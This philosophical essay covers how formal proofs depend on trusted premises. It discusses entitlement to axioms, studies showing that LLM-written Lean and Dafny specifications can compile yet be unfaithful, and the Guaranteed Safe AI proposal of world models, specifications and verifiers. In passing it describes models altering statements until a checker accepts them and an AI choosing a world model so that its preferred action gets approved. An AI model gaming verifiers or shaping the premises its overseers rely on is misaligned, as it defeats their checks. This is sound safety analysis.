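In 1907 Russell argued that conclusions often support the axioms they are derived from. We are more certain that 2 + 2 = 4 than of the logical axioms from which he derived it, and we believe the axioms partly because they yield such truths. Kurt Gödel later suggested that an axiom might have so many verifiable consequences that we would have to accept it much as we accept a well-established physical theory, even if it was not self-evident. Justifying axioms this way makes mathematics more like science and leaves the same kind of uncertainty. For example, the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" is false, but checking its consequences by finite calculation would never reveal this.

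Crispin Wright answers that we may rely on some premises without evidence for them. Roughly, we have what he calls an entitlement to trust a presupposition of an inquiry if we have no sufficient reason to think it false, and if any attempt to justify it would rest on further presuppositions that are no more secure. The consistency of arithmetic may qualify, since Gentzen's proof of it rests on assumptions that are arguably no more secure. The premise that a memory chip returns the value last written to it does not qualify, because the designers can test the chip. An entitlement gives no reason to think that the premise is true, so it can explain why relying on arithmetic is reasonable but cannot satisfy someone who asks for evidence.

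Tyler Burge uses the word a little differently, for the right to rely on resources such as memory while reasoning. A mathematician who remembers proving a lemma may use it without first testing her memory, unless she has reason to suspect a mistake. Duede and Davey, in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, follow Burge in extending this right to the program with which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in the 1970s. The program checked 1,834 basic maps the way they would have, and they understood each step. A neural network that had never misclassified a map would supply only inductive evidence, because nobody could say what method it used. Duede and Davey think that attaching a transparent proof checker restores the right. That seems correct for the steps of a proof, but it does not extend to premises a neural network has proposed.

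Leon Horsten applies the idea of entitlement to a person who already accepts a system such as Peano arithmetic. Many logicians hold that such a person is implicitly committed to more than the system proves, including its consistency. Horsten argues that the person can reach a warranted belief in the system's consistency by reflecting on their acceptance of it, although the reflection does not justify the belief. M's designers rely on a similar commitment when they add the soundness scheme for S. Walter Dean has objected that some philosophical positions involve accepting a system while deliberately not accepting anything beyond it. In any case, the commitment only extends whatever trust someone already has in S.

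### Choosing a premise for what it yields

If consequences can support an axiom, M might adopt any premise because it lets M prove A0. Whether this is circular depends on what else supports the premise and A0.

In 1904 Ernst Zermelo proved that every set can be well-ordered, meaning that its members can be put in an order in which every non-empty part has a first member. His proof used the axiom of choice, which allows one to choose a member from each of infinitely many non-empty sets at once. Given the other usual axioms, the axiom and the theorem imply each other, so someone who accepted the axiom only because it gives the theorem would be making a premise-circular argument. Zermelo answered his critics in 1908 by defending the axiom as evident and by listing other results, outside this dispute, that mathematicians needed it to prove. The appeal to consequences is legitimate because of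 those other results.

An axiom may gain support from consequences that people have checked in other ways, and some of that support may then extend to a new theorem proved from it. Using the axiom to prove a consequence that was already checked adds little support for that consequence, though the proof may explain why it holds. Circularity is harmful when nothing else supports the conclusion and the premise's only merit is that it yields the conclusion.

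Suppose M cannot finish its proof of A0 until it adds the axiom "no list has more than a million entries". If the designers know from the system's records that this is true, the proof is fine. If M added the axiom because it made the proof work, it has only moved the gap from the proof to the axioms. A command that lists the axioms will show the addition, but someone has to ask what supports it.

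### Whether a formal statement says what someone meant

Most people state mathematical claims and program requirements in ordinary language, and language models now often translate them into formal languages such as Lean. Lean rejects a translation that breaks its rules of grammar and types, but it can't check whether one that compiles has the intended meaning.

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured the difference on 227 statements from university textbooks. They counted a translation as acceptable if it compiled and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, each scored it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. Only GPT-5.2 judged the two newest systems.

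| System | Compiles | Judges accept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with feedback from Lean | 89.4% | 55.9% |
| GPT-5.2 with feedback, search and a drafting tool | 87.2% | 57.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% |

Three people reviewed all 67 of the third system's translations that compiled but that the judges rejected. A majority of the reviewers found real errors in 54, so at least 27 per cent of that system's compiling translations were unfaithful. A model that edits its translation until Lean reports no errors may end up with a different theorem. Feedback from Lean helped GPT-5.2 produce many more faithful translations, but it also raised the number that compiled but were rejected from 9 to 76.

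According to one textbook statement, a non-empty set of matrices that is closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The translation left out the requirement that the matrices have inverses. Lean's main library assigns the zero matrix as the "inverse" of any matrix that lacks one, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition in the translation but doesn't contain the identity. The formal statement is therefore false, and a failed search for a proof might alert someone to the error. Other translations were tautologies or had conditions that nothing could satisfy, and these are more dangerous because they are easy to prove.

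The newest models seem much better. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, rejected 54 translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but a review by Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol found real errors in only 4 of them. Most of the other rejections were mistakes by the judge. However, Opus 5.5 was reviewing some of its own work, and the textbooks are public. Nobody reviewed the translations that the judge accepted, so the study gives no overall error rate for these models. Even people can disagree about what a statement means. In one audit, pairs of reviewers agreed on between 76 and 91 per cent of the cases.

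Lean can reveal some translation errors without a judge. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) considers problems that should have a single answer. If Lean accepts proofs for two different answers, the formal statement must be wrong. For instance, if a translation of "find the positive number whose square is 9" omits "positive", both 3 and −3 can be proved correct. This test flagged 1.8 per cent of the problems that GPT-5.6 Sol had translated. It misses unfaithful statements that have only one provable answer, so that figure is not the full error rate. Across several experiments, two judges called 187 of 225 flagged statements unfaithful and 17 faithful. They changed their verdicts on all 17 after learning that Lean had accepted two answers.

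Translation is also less reliable when the original is wrong. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean. Experts judged that it misrepresented about 2 per cent of correct steps and 18 per cent of incorrect ones. One main cause was that a step containing a mistake would not compile, so the system corrected it, despite an instruction to preserve the student's meaning. Someone checking whether an argument is valid needs the translation to keep such mistakes.

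The results for programs are similar. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together solved 98.2 per cent of 110 tasks in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Tests caught specifications that were too weak even though the verifier had accepted the code. According to the study, the tests exposed every defect in the specifications, but this depends on having good tests. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) found that only a small fraction of specifications contradicted themselves, which is reassuring because a contradiction can be used to prove anything. *AfterVibe* (2026) summarises other work in which Dafny specifications that passed the verifier were often wrong, and in which running a specification on examples revealed errors that language-model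 judges had missed.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Even when the specification of a sorting program is faithful, a proof that the program meets it can rest on a false assumption about the computer. The proof may treat numbers as having no upper limit, whereas many programs store them only up to 2,147,483,647. If the program finds the middle of a very long list by adding two positions and halving the sum, the sum can exceed that limit and come out negative, and the program then fails despite the proof.

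Premises about the world matter most for AI systems that act in it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers of highly capable AI should have to provide a quantitative guarantee with three components:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world, including what is uncertain.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
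- The verifier provides a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

For each component, they order the approaches by how much safety each would give if it worked. World models range from trained simulators that nobody can interpret, through causal models that experts have fully audited, to models proved to be sound abstractions of the laws of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to a complete encoding of everything people might want in any situation. Verifiers range from informal tests to proofs short enough for people to read.

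The guarantee is only as strong as the world model. If a plan of n steps is proved safe according to the model, and the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, then the plan is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a million, but only about 37 per cent if ε is one in a thousand. The value of ε cannot be proved within the model, so someone has to find it another way.

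The most direct attempt to build such tools is Safeguarded AI, a programme that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began in 2024. It planned to fund a team to develop specialised AI systems. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that Dalrymple, then the programme's director, stopped the selection because he expected ordinary frontier models to soon acquire most of the needed abilities. Ammann's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moves the £18 million meant for that team to software tools that let AI agents write and check formal models. Cybersecurity comes first, and Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

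This choice makes sense, because a program's code is a far more exact model of its behaviour than anything available for a hospital or an economy. An earlier American programme showed that verified software could withstand sustained attacks, even on a crewed helicopter. But Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken verified systems by exploiting the hardware they run on. *Safeguarded AI* mostly sets out aims for a programme that runs until the end of 2027, so it provides little evidence yet about AI systems that act in open-ended surroundings.

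### The dispute over the first two components

Critics mostly accept that a small verifier can check a proof, but they doubt that anyone can write a world model and a specification worth checking against. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety among its priorities but says that such world models "remain challenging to construct". A specification that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, for instance, would be hard to write because whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and on many facts about their lives.

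Dalrymple and colleagues give several replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately. They argue that a model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee weakens when knowledge is poor. They also argue that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, that would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. Finally, they point out that every other approach to safety also makes assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit.

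The last answer is the strongest, because explicit assumptions are easier to criticise. The argument from dangerous plans proves less, because an AI might predict people well through billions of numbers that nobody can read, and such a model would give auditors nothing to check. Dalrymple and colleagues expect a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for models of human behaviour. They suggest allowing for a range of possible behaviours and requiring safety for each one.

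Nora Ammann, a co-author, develops this suggestion in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A world model does not have to be exact. It can set a bound, such as a temperature staying below 50 degrees, without predicting the exact value, and a proof that relies only on this bound holds for every temperature below it. If a monitor detects readings that contradict the model, it can hand control to a simpler backup system. The specification might then require only that the main system never enter a state from which the backup could not recover, instead of defining harm.

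One critic in the discussion below the post, who had attended the workshop where the paper took shape, called the claim that useful models of this kind are feasible "risible" and the proposal "vaporware". Monitoring tests the premises, which the proof takes for granted, so he went too far in also thinking that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. His doubt about feasibility is harder to answer, because a model that allows for everything is never wrong but also proves nothing. For example, it is safe to assume that the temperature will stay below 10,000 degrees, but that assumption doesn't help show that a pump won't melt. Another commenter asked what a cautious but useful model of human psychology would look like, and nobody in the discussion supplied one.

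The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Ammann recommends the approach for well-understood systems such as electrical grids and supply chains, but does not think it suits chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Martinez Suñe rejects Andrew Dickson's description of the proposal as a promise of zero failures, because the specification may allow a small probability of harm.

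The disagreement is then about how many important risks fall within well-understood systems. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, gives the example of machines that make DNA. A board of experts would keep a list of permitted sequences, and the machine would provably make only those. This would be valuable if dangerous requests became common, but the proof wouldn't show that the listed sequences are safe, which would still depend on the board.

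### When the AI writes its own premises

Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to do much of the work on the first two components. Language models could write world models as programs for experts to audit, or assemble specifications from parts that people have checked. They could also look for cases where two proposed specifications disagree. For the sorting program, the list 3, 1, 3 distinguishes "the same values appear" from "each value appears equally often".

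Whether a kernel accepts a proof does not depend on who wrote it, but the premises may well be true or false depending on their source. If the designers accept a world model only because M produced it, their confidence in A0 again depends on trusting M, which the separate checker was supposed to make unnecessary.

In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), language models wrote specifications for programs, some of which were faulty. Only about a quarter of the faulty programs received a specification that was both well-formed and consistent with the original requirement. Verification usually failed on the faulty code, as it should. It sometimes succeeded, more often because the faulty program had misled the model than because the specification was merely too weak.

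A proof is premise-circular when M derives the specification from the program it is verifying, and no kernel can detect this. Suppose M reads a sorting program that drops repeated entries, writes the specification "the output is in order and contains every value that occurs in the input", and proves that the program meets it. M wrote the second clause to match what the program does, so the proof only confirms behavior that M had already read from the code. The designers can avoid this circle by having someone write the specification from the requirements before looking at the code.

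Training a translator and a prover together, as Dalrymple and colleagues describe, can introduce a subtler bias. If the prover proves a translated statement, and that statement helps to prove others in the way the original did, the training loop treats the translation as correct and trains on it. Proof is some evidence of a good translation, since many mistranslations of true theorems are false. But the loop also favours mistranslations that are easier to prove than the original. *LeanSide* shows a related preference for statements that the software will accept. The usefulness requirement offers some protection, because a tautology does not help to prove anything else.

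People can check a world model against observations, which gives it an advantage over a self-endorsement. If M's model predicts the wrong temperature, a thermometer will show it. But many models fit the same readings and make different predictions for conditions nobody has tested. Ammann proposes limiting what a dangerous AI can communicate by requiring a proof that its solution is the only correct one, so that it can only give that solution or decline. This would work for some well-defined problems but not for writing a world model, because the evidence rarely rules out all but one model, and an AI that wanted a particular action approved could choose among those that remain.

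People therefore still have to examine the premises. *Safeguarded AI* acknowledges that trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Having only these to check can save much work, as it did for readers of the Lean proofs about FairBot, who had to judge only the basic definitions. The programme also funds tools that would show reviewers hidden assumptions and counterexamples, but the tools that select what reviewers see may also be AI systems. Ammann lists as one of the programme's open questions how far people can rely on AI help without trusting it blindly.

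The designers can write the two requirements for a sorting program themselves in a few minutes. If A0 is "this change to the power grid will not cause a blackout", the model of the grid may be too large for anyone to write or read in full. The designers would then need to compare the model's predictions with records that M has not seen, and have people who know the grid look for conditions the model leaves out.
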